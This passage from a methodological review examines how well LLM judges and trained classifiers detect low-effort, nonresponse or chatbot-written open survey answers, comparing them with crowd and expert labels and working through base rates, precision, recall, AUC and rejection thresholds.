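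Training a detector for each question works much better under controlled conditions. In *Survey data contamination through Large Language Models*, Höhne, Claassen and colleagues (2026) trained BERT models to separate answers by Gemini 1.5 Pro from answers to a German Facebook survey, and reached F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99. One clue was "is", a colloquial spelling of "ist", which Gemini used when imitating ordinary people. But the detectors were tested on answers from the same model and prompts they were trained on, so respondents who use another chatbot or their own prompts may be harder to catch.

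Wang and colleagues had more success with the agents by looking at all of a respondent's answers together. Their method uses four cues: the length of the shortest answer, how much the lengths vary, how closely answers resemble their questions, and how many questions the respondent answered. It compares each cue with its value among five respondents known to be human:

score(r) = max over c of s(c) × (c(r) − m(c)) / d(c)

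Here c(r) is the value of cue c for respondent r, m(c) is the median among the known humans, and d(c) is their median distance from it. The sign s(c) is +1 if AI tends to have higher values and −1 if lower. For example, if the humans' shortest answers have a median of 2 words and a median distance of 1, a respondent whose shortest answer has 6 words scores 4 on that cue. Only the highest of a respondent's four cue scores is used.

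This raised the average AUROC on agents from 0.61 to 0.75. With the threshold set to flag 5% of humans, it caught only 28% of the agents, so it is better suited to choosing which respondents to check than to rejecting them. It is still relevant to effort because uneven answers turn out to be a human trait, with people often writing two words in one box and thirty in the next.

### Evidence from outside the text

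Survey software can record how participants enter their answers. A single paste is weak evidence of LLM use, since 30.7% of participants in the drone survey copied or pasted at least once. Xu and Malkin therefore looked for people who copied survey text and then pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open question. They also counted anyone who admitted to using an LLM. Switching browser tabs was a poor indicator, and the number of mouse clicks was useless.

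These records can also mislead. Prolific warns that such signals are noisy on their own and wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Retyping a chatbot's answer leaves no paste event. *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025) studied this case by recording 69 people as they wrote their own text, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers or retyped them. Xu and Malkin doubt that many survey respondents would retype answers, because it would save them no time.

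When pasting was blocked on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of 51 participants gave answers such as a bare "yes", or "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. An LLM judge could easily flag these answers. Low effort may therefore be more visible in the text when respondents cannot easily copy someone else's writing.

Researchers can also check effort by looking at a person's answers to other questions. *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States* included absurd statements such as "Can teleport across time and space" and flagged people who did not disagree. It also flagged anyone who averaged under two seconds per item. That limit suits rating scales, but for typed answers a researcher would also have to consider the length of the text.

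An and colleagues checked their effort scores only against human ratings, and no published study appears to have compared LLM effort scores with typing records or attention checks. Researchers could record keystrokes, have an LLM score the answers, and test whether, among answers of the same length, those with higher scores took longer to compose. Time is an imperfect standard, because people who type slowly or are interrupted also take longer. Researchers could instead ask a random half of the respondents to answer carefully and the other half to finish as fast as possible, but people may not behave naturally under such instructions. Xu and Malkin ran a pilot that randomly assigned 88 students to use or avoid an LLM, and found that the students did not behave like paid online participants.

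## Crowd workers and experts as the standard of comparison

Researchers check LLM judges against people because no instrument measures how relevant or complete an answer is. In a well-known early comparison, *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) had ChatGPT and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers label political texts. ChatGPT's labels matched those of trained research assistants more often than the crowd workers' labels did.

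This test measured ChatGPT and crowd workers against labels from research assistants. ChatGPT could not have outperformed the assistants, because every departure from their labels counted as a mistake. Later studies have used crowd workers, students and experts as the standard, and the choice considerably affects how good an LLM judge appears.

### What crowd and expert labels can show

Crowd labels show how ordinary readers understand a text when they follow written instructions. Individual workers make many mistakes, but averaging their labels removes some of them. If three workers each label 80% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes because they misread the rubric in the same way, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and the errors don't show up as disagreement between workers.

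An expert's label shows whether someone who would use the answer considers it good. A marketing researcher, for example, knows what a client can act on, which a crowd worker may know only if the instructions explain it. But many studies use just one expert, so they can't measure how often another expert would have disagreed. If the expert gets 10% of yes/no labels wrong, a perfect judge will score 90%, and researchers can't tell from the labels that the mistakes are the expert's.

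### The expert, the crowd and the LLM in one study

An and colleagues report how well the expert, the crowd and the LLM judge (gpt-4o-mini) agreed with one another on English answers. The figures are Spearman's rho:

| | Expert and LLM | Crowd and LLM | Expert and crowd | Crowd workers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Relevance | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
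| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Overall quality | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

The LLM was closer to the expert than the crowd was on all four measures. The crowd was also closer to the LLM than to the expert, except on relevance, where the two figures were nearly equal.

Noise in the crowd scores is unlikely to explain why the crowd agreed less with the expert than the LLM did on relevance and completeness. Random errors lower a correlation, which can be corrected for by dividing it by the square root of the scores' reliability. The crowd workers' relevance scores correlated with one another at 0.79, so their average should be at least that reliable. Dividing the crowd's correlation with the expert, 0.66, by the square root of 0.79 gives 0.74, still well below the LLM's 0.86. The same correction gives 0.73 for completeness, compared with the LLM's 0.82. For effort it gives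 0.79, so noise could account for most of the gap on that measure.

The crowd and the expert therefore probably had different ideas of relevance and completeness, and the LLM's were closer to the expert's. The instructions may be one reason. An and colleagues designed the LLM's rubric, which takes up a page for each measure, to match how marketing researchers assess quality. The only guidelines they print for the human annotators are short labels such as "Partially Relevant". A marketing expert could fill in the rest from experience, but a crowd worker had to guess.

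The paper does not specify which English answers have both expert and crowd labels, so the correlations may come from different sets of answers and be hard to compare. If they all come from the same 94 answers, the 95% interval for relevance is roughly 0.80 to 0.90 for the correlation of 0.86 and 0.53 to 0.76 for the correlation of 0.66, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 0.82 and 0.81 for effort is negligible.

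### An expert reading in translation

The order changes for the Korean answers, which the expert rated only on overall quality and acceptance. For overall quality, rho was 0.70 between the LLM and the crowd, 0.60 between the LLM and the expert, and 0.53 between the expert and the crowd.

An and colleagues suspect that translation affected the expert's judgments. The LLM judged the Korean originals, and the crowd workers presumably read them too, but the expert read English versions. A translator can easily lose the tone of an answer or make a careless sentence read better than the original.

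Translation may not be the whole explanation. The crowd workers also agreed with one another less in Korean (0.61) than in English (0.87), so the Korean answers may have been harder to rate. An expert who reads Korean could have settled this by rating the originals. Without such ratings, the expert labels for the Korean answers are weak evidence about the LLM, whether or not they match its ratings.

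### The same codebook for LLMs, students and crowd workers

Nakamura and colleagues removed the difference in instructions by giving everyone the same codebook, a document that defines each label and explains when to use it. Each of the 14 tasks came from a published political science study and consisted of answering a yes/no question about each of 100 texts, for example whether a campaign message attacks the opponent. GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks from the published articles, and the team checked and revised them.

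Thirteen LLMs labelled every text. The oldest was Mistral 7B, a small model from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The three authors, all doctoral students, labelled the same texts. They did not train together or discuss difficult cases, because that would have given them information that the LLMs lacked.

The table shows average values of Krippendorff's alpha, with the tasks divided by how well the students agreed:

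| | Students with one another | LLMs with individual students (except Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

These figures measure agreement between individuals, so the LLMs do not benefit from averaging. When Nakamura and colleagues compared the LLMs with the students' majority vote instead, alpha rose by 0.08 on average. In the seven less reliable tasks, the LLMs agreed with the students more than the students agreed with one another. This can happen if each student has quirks that the others do not share and the LLM's labels fall between the students' labels.

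The students are a modest standard of comparison. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that coders who had trained together would probably have agreed more closely. The LLMs might have fallen short of that standard. The students had also designed the study, so they knew what it was testing.

A second test, on three datasets for which other researchers had written the codebook and supplied labels, answers some of these doubts. On a task about nostalgia in party politics, the original coders had an average alpha of 0.56 with one another. GPT-5.5 had an alpha of 0.54 with those coders, and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had 0.57. On another task, with 12 categories of political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had alphas of 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the students averaged 0.46.

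### Where the crowd fell behind

Nakamura and colleagues collected the crowd labels from 165 Americans, whom they recruited through CloudResearch and randomly assigned to one task each. They kept the work short by using 20 texts per task, the ten on which the LLMs agreed most and the ten on which the LLMs agreed least. The average alpha with the students was 0.33 for the LLMs and 0.20 for the crowd workers, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.03 to 0.23.

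The LLMs were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 tasks. They did much worse than the crowd workers (0.22 versus 0.43) on one task, which asked whether descriptions of government-backed news videos portrayed the West as dysfunctional. Choosing better-informed workers might not have helped much overall, since political knowledge and education made no reliable difference once the analysis accounted for the task.

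For two of the tasks, the team also recruited five outside experts with doctorates and relevant research experience. One task was about climate change as a security issue and the other about fiscal policy in World Bank loans. The table shows how often pairs of people, or a person and an LLM, gave the same label:

| | Texts on which LLMs agreed most | Texts on which LLMs agreed least |
|---|---|---|
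| Experts with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Students with one another | 93% | 60% |
| Experts with students | 90% | 56% |
| Experts with LLMs | 90% | 56% |
| Experts with crowd workers | 68% | 66% |
| Crowd workers with one another | 60% | 66% |

On the easy texts, an LLM could stand in for another expert about as well as a doctoral student could. The crowd workers' 60% agreement is poor, because two people answering a yes/no question by coin toss would agree half the time.

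On the hard texts, even the experts often disagreed with one another, and the crowd workers matched them slightly more often than the LLMs did. There were only 20 hard texts across the two tasks, so the ten-point difference amounts to about two texts and may be chance. Still, the LLMs' advantage over the crowd in these two tasks came from the easy texts.

### Texts that divide everyone

The experts had trouble with the hard texts, and more generally, texts that divided one group also tended to divide the others. Nakamura and colleagues tested this by setting aside one student at a time and checking whether the other two agreed. In the seven more reliable tasks, the LLMs matched the student set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they did not.

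This drop is weaker evidence than it seems. If people are divided over a text, the third student's label is hard to predict, so even a flawless judge would match it less often. It is more telling to compare the LLMs only with one another. For this the team used Gini impurity:

G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of LLMs that answer "yes". G is 0 if all the LLMs give the same answer and 0.5 if they are evenly split. In the more reliable tasks, G averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.25 on texts where they were split, which is about the value when two of 13 LLMs answer differently from the rest. The crowd workers' impurity was also higher on the split texts, at 0.37 compared with 0.27.

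A mismatch between an LLM and a human label therefore doesn't by itself show that the LLM is wrong, and Nakamura and colleagues question whether human labels should take precedence at all. A more immediate use of the finding is to run several LLMs and have people read the answers where the LLMs differ. This would still miss any mistake that the LLMs share. On the easy texts, the LLMs agreed with one another 99% of the time but with the experts only 90% of the time. Much of that difference may be ordinary variation among experts, since the experts agreed with one another only slightly more often than they agreed with the LLMs.

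### Rewriting the codebook

Some disagreement comes from unclear instructions, which researchers can fix. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their least reliable tasks, which asked whether advice given to American leaders during Cold War crises concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They defined the terms more clearly, listed what to include and exclude, and explained how to treat mixed cases.

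The students' alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent LLMs reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The students may have improved partly because they had seen the texts before and had written the new rules themselves. The crowd workers provide a cleaner test because they were randomly assigned to a codebook. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old codebook and 0.36 with the new one. Their agreement with the students also rose, from 60% to 66%, but only 22 workers took part in this comparison, and the increase was not statistically significant.

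Survey researchers face the same problem if their rubric does not say whether "I don't know" counts as a relevant answer. Two careful people will label it differently, and the LLM will be wrong according to one of them. Collecting more labels with the same rubric would give a more precise estimate of how often people disagree, but it would not settle which label is correct.

### One LLM against hundreds of crowd workers

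*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) compared an LLM judge with a much larger crowd. The benchmark tests whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking for missing information instead of guessing. OpenAI's o3 scored each chatbot reply by starting from ten points and deducting points for each fault it found from a list. The team also had 468 Prolific workers assess 900 of the replies, about five to each reply.

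The alpha between o3 and the workers' average score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between a typical worker and the average of the others. Both figures compare a single judge with an average, so the comparison is fairer than many. However, alpha is also lower for workers who rank the replies like everyone else but are consistently stricter. Some of the gap may therefore reflect strictness, which a researcher could correct for, rather than poorer judgment.

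Sturgeon and colleagues do not treat the crowd workers' judgments as ground truth. They tended to agree with o3 when they looked at cases where it and the workers differed, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked knowledge or time. Their opinion carries some weight because they know what the rubric was meant to capture, but it would carry more if they had compared the verdicts without knowing which came from o3.

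o3 predicted the crowd's average opinion better than most individual workers would have. This result cannot show how o3 compares with an expert, such as a teacher judging whether a reply helps a student learn. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend testing this with professional educators.

### Experts who find more problems

Expertise should matter most where faults are hard to see. One such task is finding flaws in survey questions, rather than in the answers. In *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4, a group of novices and an expert each checked 118 draft questions against a list of 27 possible problems, such as vague wording or a missing time period. GPT-4 found an average of 3.5 problems per question, the novices 6.3 and the expert 12.1.

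The novices were students on a questionnaire design course who were checking their own questions, which might have made them lenient. But a research assistant who had not written the questions checked 30 of them and found about as many problems as the students did.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that LLMs detect problems more like novices than like experts. GPT-4 agreed with the novices on 74% of decisions and with the expert on 63%. However, GPT-4 flagged only 13% of the possible problems and the novices 24%, so they would have agreed on about 70% of decisions by chance. The expert flagged 45%, so chance agreement with GPT-4 would be about 54%. Kappa calculated from these totals is roughly 0.13 between GPT-4 and the novices and 0.20 between GPT-4 and the expert. This calculation is crude because it pools 27 different decisions, but it suggests that GPT-4 resembled the novices mainly in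 how few problems it flagged rather than in which ones.

Roberts and colleagues caution that the expert's longer list of problems may include many false alarms, and they did not test the questions on respondents to see which problems were real. Still, GPT-4 often missed double-barrelled questions, which ask about two things at once. Many of these misses were probably real, because that flaw is fairly objective.

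GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models do better. On the 30 questions used for a second comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, found 6.1 problems per question, compared with 4.3 for GPT-4 and about 6.5 for the novices. It was especially good at finding problems that could bias the answers, such as sensitive wording. It caught 62% of those the main expert had flagged, while GPT-4 caught 21% and the novices 42%.

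Three experts checked these 30 questions, and their averages ranged from 7.3 to 11.3 problems. If the study had used only the expert who found the fewest, Claude would have seemed almost as thorough as an expert. When a study uses a single expert, as An and colleagues did, readers cannot tell whether that expert is unusually strict or lenient.

### How several experts become one standard

When several experts label the same text, researchers must decide how to combine the labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLMs to evaluate health-related output. In the 13 studies whose agreement rates it compared, LLM judges agreed with experts 66% to 96% of the time. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

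Matching at least one expert is an easy test, because either answer to a yes/no question passes whenever the experts disagree. Suppose three experts are split on 40% of texts. A judge that guesses at random will pass on all of those and half of the rest, or 70% in total. The same judge will score 50% when measured against the majority.

The health study may have used more than two labels, in which case 51% could be well above chance. Interpreting that figure also requires knowing how often one expert matched the majority of the others. If that rate was close to 51%, the judge did as well as an expert on a task where experts hardly agree. If it was 80%, the judge did much worse than an expert. The 83% can show only that the judge's verdicts usually fell within the range of expert opinion.

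### Human labels that depend on an LLM

All these comparisons assume that people chose their labels without help from an LLM. But crowd workers, like the research assistants Haaland and colleagues warned about, may secretly copy a chatbot's labels, which raises their agreement with an LLM judge. For example, if honest workers agree with the judge 75% of the time, chatbots agree with it 95% of the time, and a fifth of the workers copy a chatbot, the measured agreement is 79%.

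Secret chatbot use has a different effect when an expert sets the standard. If the chatbot is better at the task than the workers are, copying from it brings the crowd's labels closer to the expert's, which makes the LLM's advantage over the crowd look smaller than it is. Such copying would therefore not easily explain why LLMs outperformed crowd workers in the studies by An and Nakamura and their colleagues.

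It is uncertain how often people use chatbots to label text. Sehgal and colleagues found a 1% rate of ChatGPT assistance on Prolific, but that figure covers all kinds of study, not just labelling. Clicking "yes" or "no" takes little effort, so people have less to gain from a chatbot than when they must also write explanations, as Sturgeon and colleagues asked them to do.

Nakamura and colleagues blocked copy-and-paste and screened for bots. Their results also suggest that few workers used a chatbot, at least in the two tasks that the experts labelled. On the easy texts, the workers agreed with one another 60% of the time, while the LLMs agreed with one another 99% of the time. Workers who copied the LLMs' answers would have agreed almost as often as the LLMs did.

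Human labels can also lose their independence when reviewers see the LLM's label first and correct it only if they think it is wrong. This saves time, but reviewers may accept a doubtful label they would not have chosen themselves. If a reviewer would disagree with 20% of the labels when working alone but changes only half of those, the LLM's measured agreement will be 90% instead of 80%.

A similar problem arises if reviewers recheck only the answers on which the LLM and the first human label differ. Suppose they differ on 100 of 1,000 answers, and the reviewers side with the LLM on 60 of those. The LLM's agreement with the corrected labels then rises from 90% to 96%. Some of that improvement may be deserved, but the procedure can only raise the LLM's score, because nobody rechecks the other 900 answers, where the LLM and the first person may have made the same mistakes.

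An LLM can influence the labels even earlier. ChatGPT drafted the translations that An and colleagues' expert read, and GPT-5.5 helped write the codebooks that Nakamura and colleagues then tested it on. The second case is less worrying because GPT-5.5 did about as well on the three datasets with independent codebooks.

The simplest way to keep an LLM from influencing human labels is to collect them before anyone sees the LLM's. Researchers who need LLM suggestions to save time can have another person label a random tenth of the answers without seeing the suggestions, then compare the two sets of human labels. If the reviewers who saw the suggestions agree with the LLM much more often than the person who didn't, the suggestions probably influenced them.

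## Precision, recall and the rate of bad answers

Precision depends on both the judge and the proportion of answers that are bad, which is often much higher in test sets than in ordinary surveys. The same judge's flags could therefore be mostly right in one survey and mostly wrong in another, even if every reference label were correct.

### How the base rate changes precision

Let r be a judge's recall, b the base rate and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good answers that the judge flags by mistake. A survey of N answers contains N × b bad ones, of which the judge flags N × b × r. It also contains N × (1 − b) good ones, of which the judge flags N × (1 − b) × f. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

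precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

In the invented table of 1,000 answers, the judge flagged 100 of 120 bad answers and 30 of 880 good ones, so its recall r is 0.83, its false positive rate f is 0.034 and the share of bad answers b is 0.12. The formula gives a precision of 0.77, as before. In a survey where only 2% of answers were bad, the same judge would have a precision of 0.33.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate makes this worse. In the gibberish test by An and colleagues, where half of the English texts were gibberish, gpt-4o-mini had a recall of 0.86 and flagged none of the 50 clean texts, so its precision was 1.00. But a judge with a false-alarm rate of f has a probability of (1 − f)⁵⁰ of getting through 50 clean texts without a mistake. That probability is still 5% when f is 0.058, so with 95% confidence the test rules out only rates above about 6%. If 2% of answers are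 gibberish, precision at that rate is:

0.86 × 0.02 / (0.86 × 0.02 + 0.058 × 0.98) = 0.23

The table shows the precision of a judge with a recall of 0.86 under other assumptions:

| Share of gibberish | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5.8% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 12% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The true precision may be much higher than 0.23, but 50 clean texts are too few to tell. If 2% of texts are gibberish, a researcher would need about 1,500 clean texts with no false alarms to be equally confident that precision is at least 0.9.

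### SANDS on two survey questions

The National Center for Health Statistics tested an early version of SANDS, its trained classifier, on complete sets of answers to two questions, so bad answers appeared at their natural rate. Cibelli Hibben and colleagues presented the results in 2022.

The first question asked what respondents had been thinking about when they reported whether they had quarantined because of the coronavirus. Human coders labelled all 6,296 answers:

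| | Coders: nonresponse | Coders: valid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDS flags the answer | 848 | 288 | 1,136 |
| SANDS lets it pass | 392 | 4,768 | 5,160 |
| Total | 1,240 | 5,056 | 6,296 |

Precision was 75% (848 of 1,136 flags), and recall was 68% (848 of 1,240 nonresponses). The false-alarm rate was 5.7%, almost the same as the worst case in the gibberish example. Three quarters of the flags were still right because 20% of the answers were nonresponse.

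Of the 392 missed answers, 61 were just "None", which the team's scheme lists as a refusal. A rule to catch these would have raised recall to 73%. The same rule would cause errors in a survey about side effects, where "None" is a valid answer.

The second question asked respondents to explain their answers about when the pandemic began and when it first affected them. This time the team did not code all 12,662 answers. Reviewers read all 1,619 answers that SANDS flagged and found that 1,372 were nonresponse, a precision of 85%.

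Recall also depends on the bad answers that SANDS let pass. To estimate their number, the reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 11,043 passed answers and found 18 that were nonresponse. If the same 1.8% applied to all the passed answers, SANDS had missed about 199, which gives:

recall = 1,372 / (1,372 + 199) = 87%

This method saved the team from reading about 10,000 answers, but the recall estimate depends heavily on those 18 answers, each of which represents 11 in the full set. If the reviewers had drawn 9 bad answers instead of 18, the estimate would have been 93%, and with 27 it would have been 82%. The team gives a 95% interval of 83% to 93%.

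Precision was higher than on the first question even though nonresponse was rarer (12% of answers), because the false-alarm rate was only about 2%. Some of that improvement may come from the review, since reviewers who know a model flagged an answer may be more likely to call it nonresponse.

### High balanced accuracy with a low F1

Von Felten's *Using Large Language Models to Detect Insufficient Effort Responding* compares GPT-4o-mini with classifiers trained on sentence embeddings, using a set of answers in which bad ones were rare. Video game players had to describe a digital game in at least 50 words. One human rater then decided whether each of the 1,551 descriptions followed the instructions, showed that the writer remembered the game, and was a valid description.

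According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, GPT-4o-mini with a few-shot prompt had a balanced accuracy of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.29 for low-effort answers. The best embedding classifier had an F1 of 0.39. The embedding classifiers missed more low-effort answers than GPT-4o-mini but raised fewer false alarms.

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the bad answers that a judge flags and the good answers that it lets pass. The summary omits the number of bad answers, but these invented counts match all three published scores:

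| | GPT-4o-mini | Embedding classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers flagged, of 48 | 45 | 17 |
| Good answers flagged, of 1,503 | 219 | 23 |
| Recall | 94% | 35% |
| Precision | 17% | 43% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

The 219 false alarms have little effect on balanced accuracy because they are only 15% of the good answers, but they lower F1 sharply because they outnumber the 45 correct flags almost five to one. The real counts may be different, but with any counts that fit both of GPT-4o-mini's scores, at most about 4% of the answers were bad and only 17% or 18% of its flags were right.

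Because only one person rated the answers, some of these false alarms may also be low-effort answers that the rater missed. Von Felten therefore suggests using an LLM as an independent second annotator and examining the cases where it and the human disagree.

### Pew's check of GPT-4o

Mercer checked GPT-4o against 1,200 answers about what politicians should know, which people had coded as relevant, nonresponse, generic praise, other non sequitur or gibberish. For the 300 answers that two people coded, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85.

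| | Agreement between GPT-4o and the human codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All categories together | 89% | 0.86 |
| Single categories | 91% to 98% | 0.92 to 0.99 |

Agreement is higher on single categories than on the overall code partly because an answer with the wrong overall code can still be classified correctly on other categories. If GPT-4o labels a gibberish answer a non sequitur, the overall code is wrong, but GPT-4o has still correctly ruled out relevant, nonresponse and praise.

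The F1 scores are harder to reconcile, since scores that are all at least 0.92 cannot average 0.86. Pew Research Center must have calculated the two kinds of F1 differently. The category scores probably also count answers correctly left out of a category, which is easy to get right when the category is rare. If so, GPT-4o could have scored 0.99 on gibberish while missing much of it.

The sample does not have the survey's natural base rate of bad answers either. The team stratified it by how many of three trap questions each respondent got wrong, to include enough answers of every quality. Trap questions have an obvious right answer and are meant to catch careless or dishonest people. Stratifying is a sensible way to collect rare bad answers, but raw precision on such a sample will usually be higher than precision on the whole survey.

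Researchers can correct for this by weighting the labelled answers to match the survey. In Pew's survey, 82% of respondents passed the trap questions. If those who passed had written only half of the labelled answers, each of their answers should count 0.82 / 0.5, or about 1.6 times, and each answer from those who failed should count 0.18 / 0.5, or about 0.4 times. Precision and recall from the weighted counts would then apply to the whole survey. Mercer does not report weighted figures, or precision and recall for problematic answers as a group.

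### Choosing a threshold

When a judge gives scores instead of verdicts, the researcher must choose a threshold below which to reject an answer. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall, the share of bad answers caught, against the false-alarm rate, the share of good answers rejected, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC used for detectors of AI text, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

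An and colleagues used such a curve to test whether their judge could decide which answers to accept. They rescaled the effort, relevance and completeness scores to run from 0 to 1, added them and rescaled the total. The hotel answer about ambience and security scored 2 of 7, 3 of 4 and 2 of 4, which gives a total of 0.51 if the three scores count equally.

The marketing expert had labelled each answer "accept", "hold" or "reject". The AUC was 0.97 in English and 0.83 in Korean, where the expert had read translations. The paper also gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the judge wrongly rejects the same share of good answers as it wrongly accepts of bad ones. The base-rate formula converts it into precision:

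| | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Equal error rate | 4% | 20% |
| Precision if 50% of answers are bad | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Precision if 12% are bad | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Precision if 2% are bad | 0.33 | 0.08 |

The AUC does not depend on the rate of bad answers, so it is useful for comparing judges across surveys. For the same reason, a researcher cannot tell from an AUC of 0.97 how many honest people the judge would reject for each bad answer it catches.

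For this test, An and colleagues counted "hold" as a rejection. They do not define "hold", but the word suggests that the expert was undecided. Survey software with this rule could refuse answers that the expert had not rejected. Two thresholds would fit the three labels better. The software could reject answers below the lower one, accept those above the higher one and send the rest to a person.

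The curves mark thresholds of 0.26 for English and 0.32 for Korean, chosen using the same answers that the paper uses to measure performance. This tends to make the error rates too low, because the best threshold for one set of answers partly fits chance patterns in that set. Suppose a judge gives random scores to 10 good and 10 bad answers. On average, the best threshold for those 20 answers will classify about 62% of them correctly, but no threshold would do better than 50% on new answers. With 50 of each, the best threshold will still classify about 56% correctly.

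A researcher should therefore choose the threshold on one set of labelled answers and measure its errors on another. An and colleagues had a separate development set, but crowd workers labelled it, and their judgments differed from the expert's. The AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, because it covers all thresholds.

### What each mistake costs

The best threshold also depends on how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that an answer is bad, k the harm of keeping a bad answer and h the harm of rejecting a good one. Rejecting the answer does less harm on average if p × k is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means:

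p > h / (h + k)

If rejecting an honest respondent is four times as harmful as keeping a bad answer, the judge should reject only answers that are at least 80% likely to be bad. Precision is an average over all rejected answers, so a judge with a precision of 80% will still reject some answers that are less than 80% likely to be bad.

If a judge rejects an honest respondent's answer, the respondent may lose the survey payment and, on some platforms, access to later surveys. The researcher loses a good answer and may end up with a biased sample. Rettig and Blom (2024) measured attention in a randomly recruited German panel and found that it varied with age, gender, education, panel experience and device. They conclude that removing inattentive respondents would probably bias the sample, and recommend shortening the questions instead. Gallup also warns that overly strict removal may affect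 some demographic groups more than others.

Bad answers also distort results, as Kennedy and colleagues showed with approval ratings, but removing too many people can do as much harm. Suppose half of honest respondents approve of a policy, while 2% of the sample is bogus and 80% of those bogus respondents approve. Keeping the bogus respondents raises measured approval from 50% to 50.6%.

Suppose a judge catches every bogus respondent but also flags 15% of honest people who write in a second language and 3% of other honest people. If second-language writers are a fifth of the honest respondents, and 70% of them approve compared with 45% of the rest, removing everyone flagged lowers approval to 49.5%. The cleaned data are almost as far from the truth as the raw data. Weighting can restore second-language writers to their proper share, but only if the researcher knows who they are, and it doesn't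 help if those removed had different opinions from those who stayed.

Pew's survey shows how large the losses can be. Mercer compared trap questions with CloudResearch's automated prescreening and with voter file matching, which keeps only people whom researchers can find in voter registration records:

| Check | Respondents it would remove, of 11,114 |
|---|---|
| Trap questions | 1,963 (18%) |
| Automated prescreening | 5,369 (48%) |
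| Voter file matching | 7,137 (64%) |

About 12% of the open answers, or roughly 1,330, were problematic. Even if prescreening had removed everyone who wrote a problematic answer, about three quarters of the people it removed would have given acceptable ones. An acceptable answer does not prove that its writer was honest, so some of these removals may have been right. Stricter checks were not always better. Mercer found that voter file matching worsened the habit of answering "yes" to everything, while trap questions nearly eliminated it.

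### Reviewing the flagged answers

To protect honest respondents, a person usually reads an answer before rejecting it. The Harris Poll's *Evaluating Open End Responses* (2024) lists manual review of open answers among the slowest and most expensive of the common quality checks. A judge can considerably reduce how much people have to read. The entry *Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS)* in the US health department's list of its AI systems describes a tool that filters out obvious nonresponse to reduce the burden on human reviewers.

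In a survey of 10,000 answers, 200 of them gibberish, a judge with the worst-case recall (86%) and false-alarm rate (5.8%) from the gibberish test would flag 172 gibberish answers and 568 good ones. A reviewer who read all 740 and made no mistakes would restore the 568 good answers, raising precision from 23% to 100%. If the reviewer instead wrongly restored a tenth of the gibberish and confirmed a twentieth of the false alarms, precision would still be about 85%, but recall would fall from 86% to 77%.

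When a person reviews the flagged answers, a false alarm does much less harm, because it takes some reading time instead of discarding an honest person's answer. This favours judges that flag more answers. With the invented counts for von Felten's study, a person would have to read 264 of the 1,551 descriptions to check GPT-4o-mini's flags and would find 45 of the 48 bad ones. Checking the embedding classifier's flags would mean reading only 40 descriptions, but would find just 17 bad ones. GPT-4o-mini would be more useful to a reviewer, even though its F1 is lower, but neither is precise enough to reject answers by itself. von Felten is more cautious and wants further validation before researchers rely on an LLM to choose which answers a person reads.

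Requiring an answer or its writer to fail two different checks also reduces false alarms if nobody has time to review the flags. Greenbook's *Humans and AI* (2023), by the market researcher Karine Pepin, recommends both using several checks and reviewing the answers the model rejects. In the gibberish example, suppose a second check catches 70% of the people who typed gibberish and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the two checks' mistakes are independent, requiring both raises precision from 23% to about 81% but lowers recall from 86% to 60%. The mistakes may not be independent, though. Someone with a poor command of the language, for example, may write an odd answer and also misread a trap question.

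Reviewing flagged answers cannot recover the bad answers that the judge passed. In the survey of 10,000, 28 of the 9,260 passed answers are bad, so a person would have to read about 330 to find each one. A random sample of the passed answers can show roughly how many bad ones remain and help correct an estimate of the overall share of bad answers, but most of the bad answers stay in the data. The estimate of how many remain is also imprecise when they are this rare. A sample of 1,000 would contain about three, which would give a 95% interval for recall of 68% to 97%.

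Review may also come too late if the judge screens answers while people are taking the survey. A researcher can restore an answer that was wrongly flagged, but someone the software turned away at the first open question will not have answered the rest.

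## Consistency and systematic error in LLM judges

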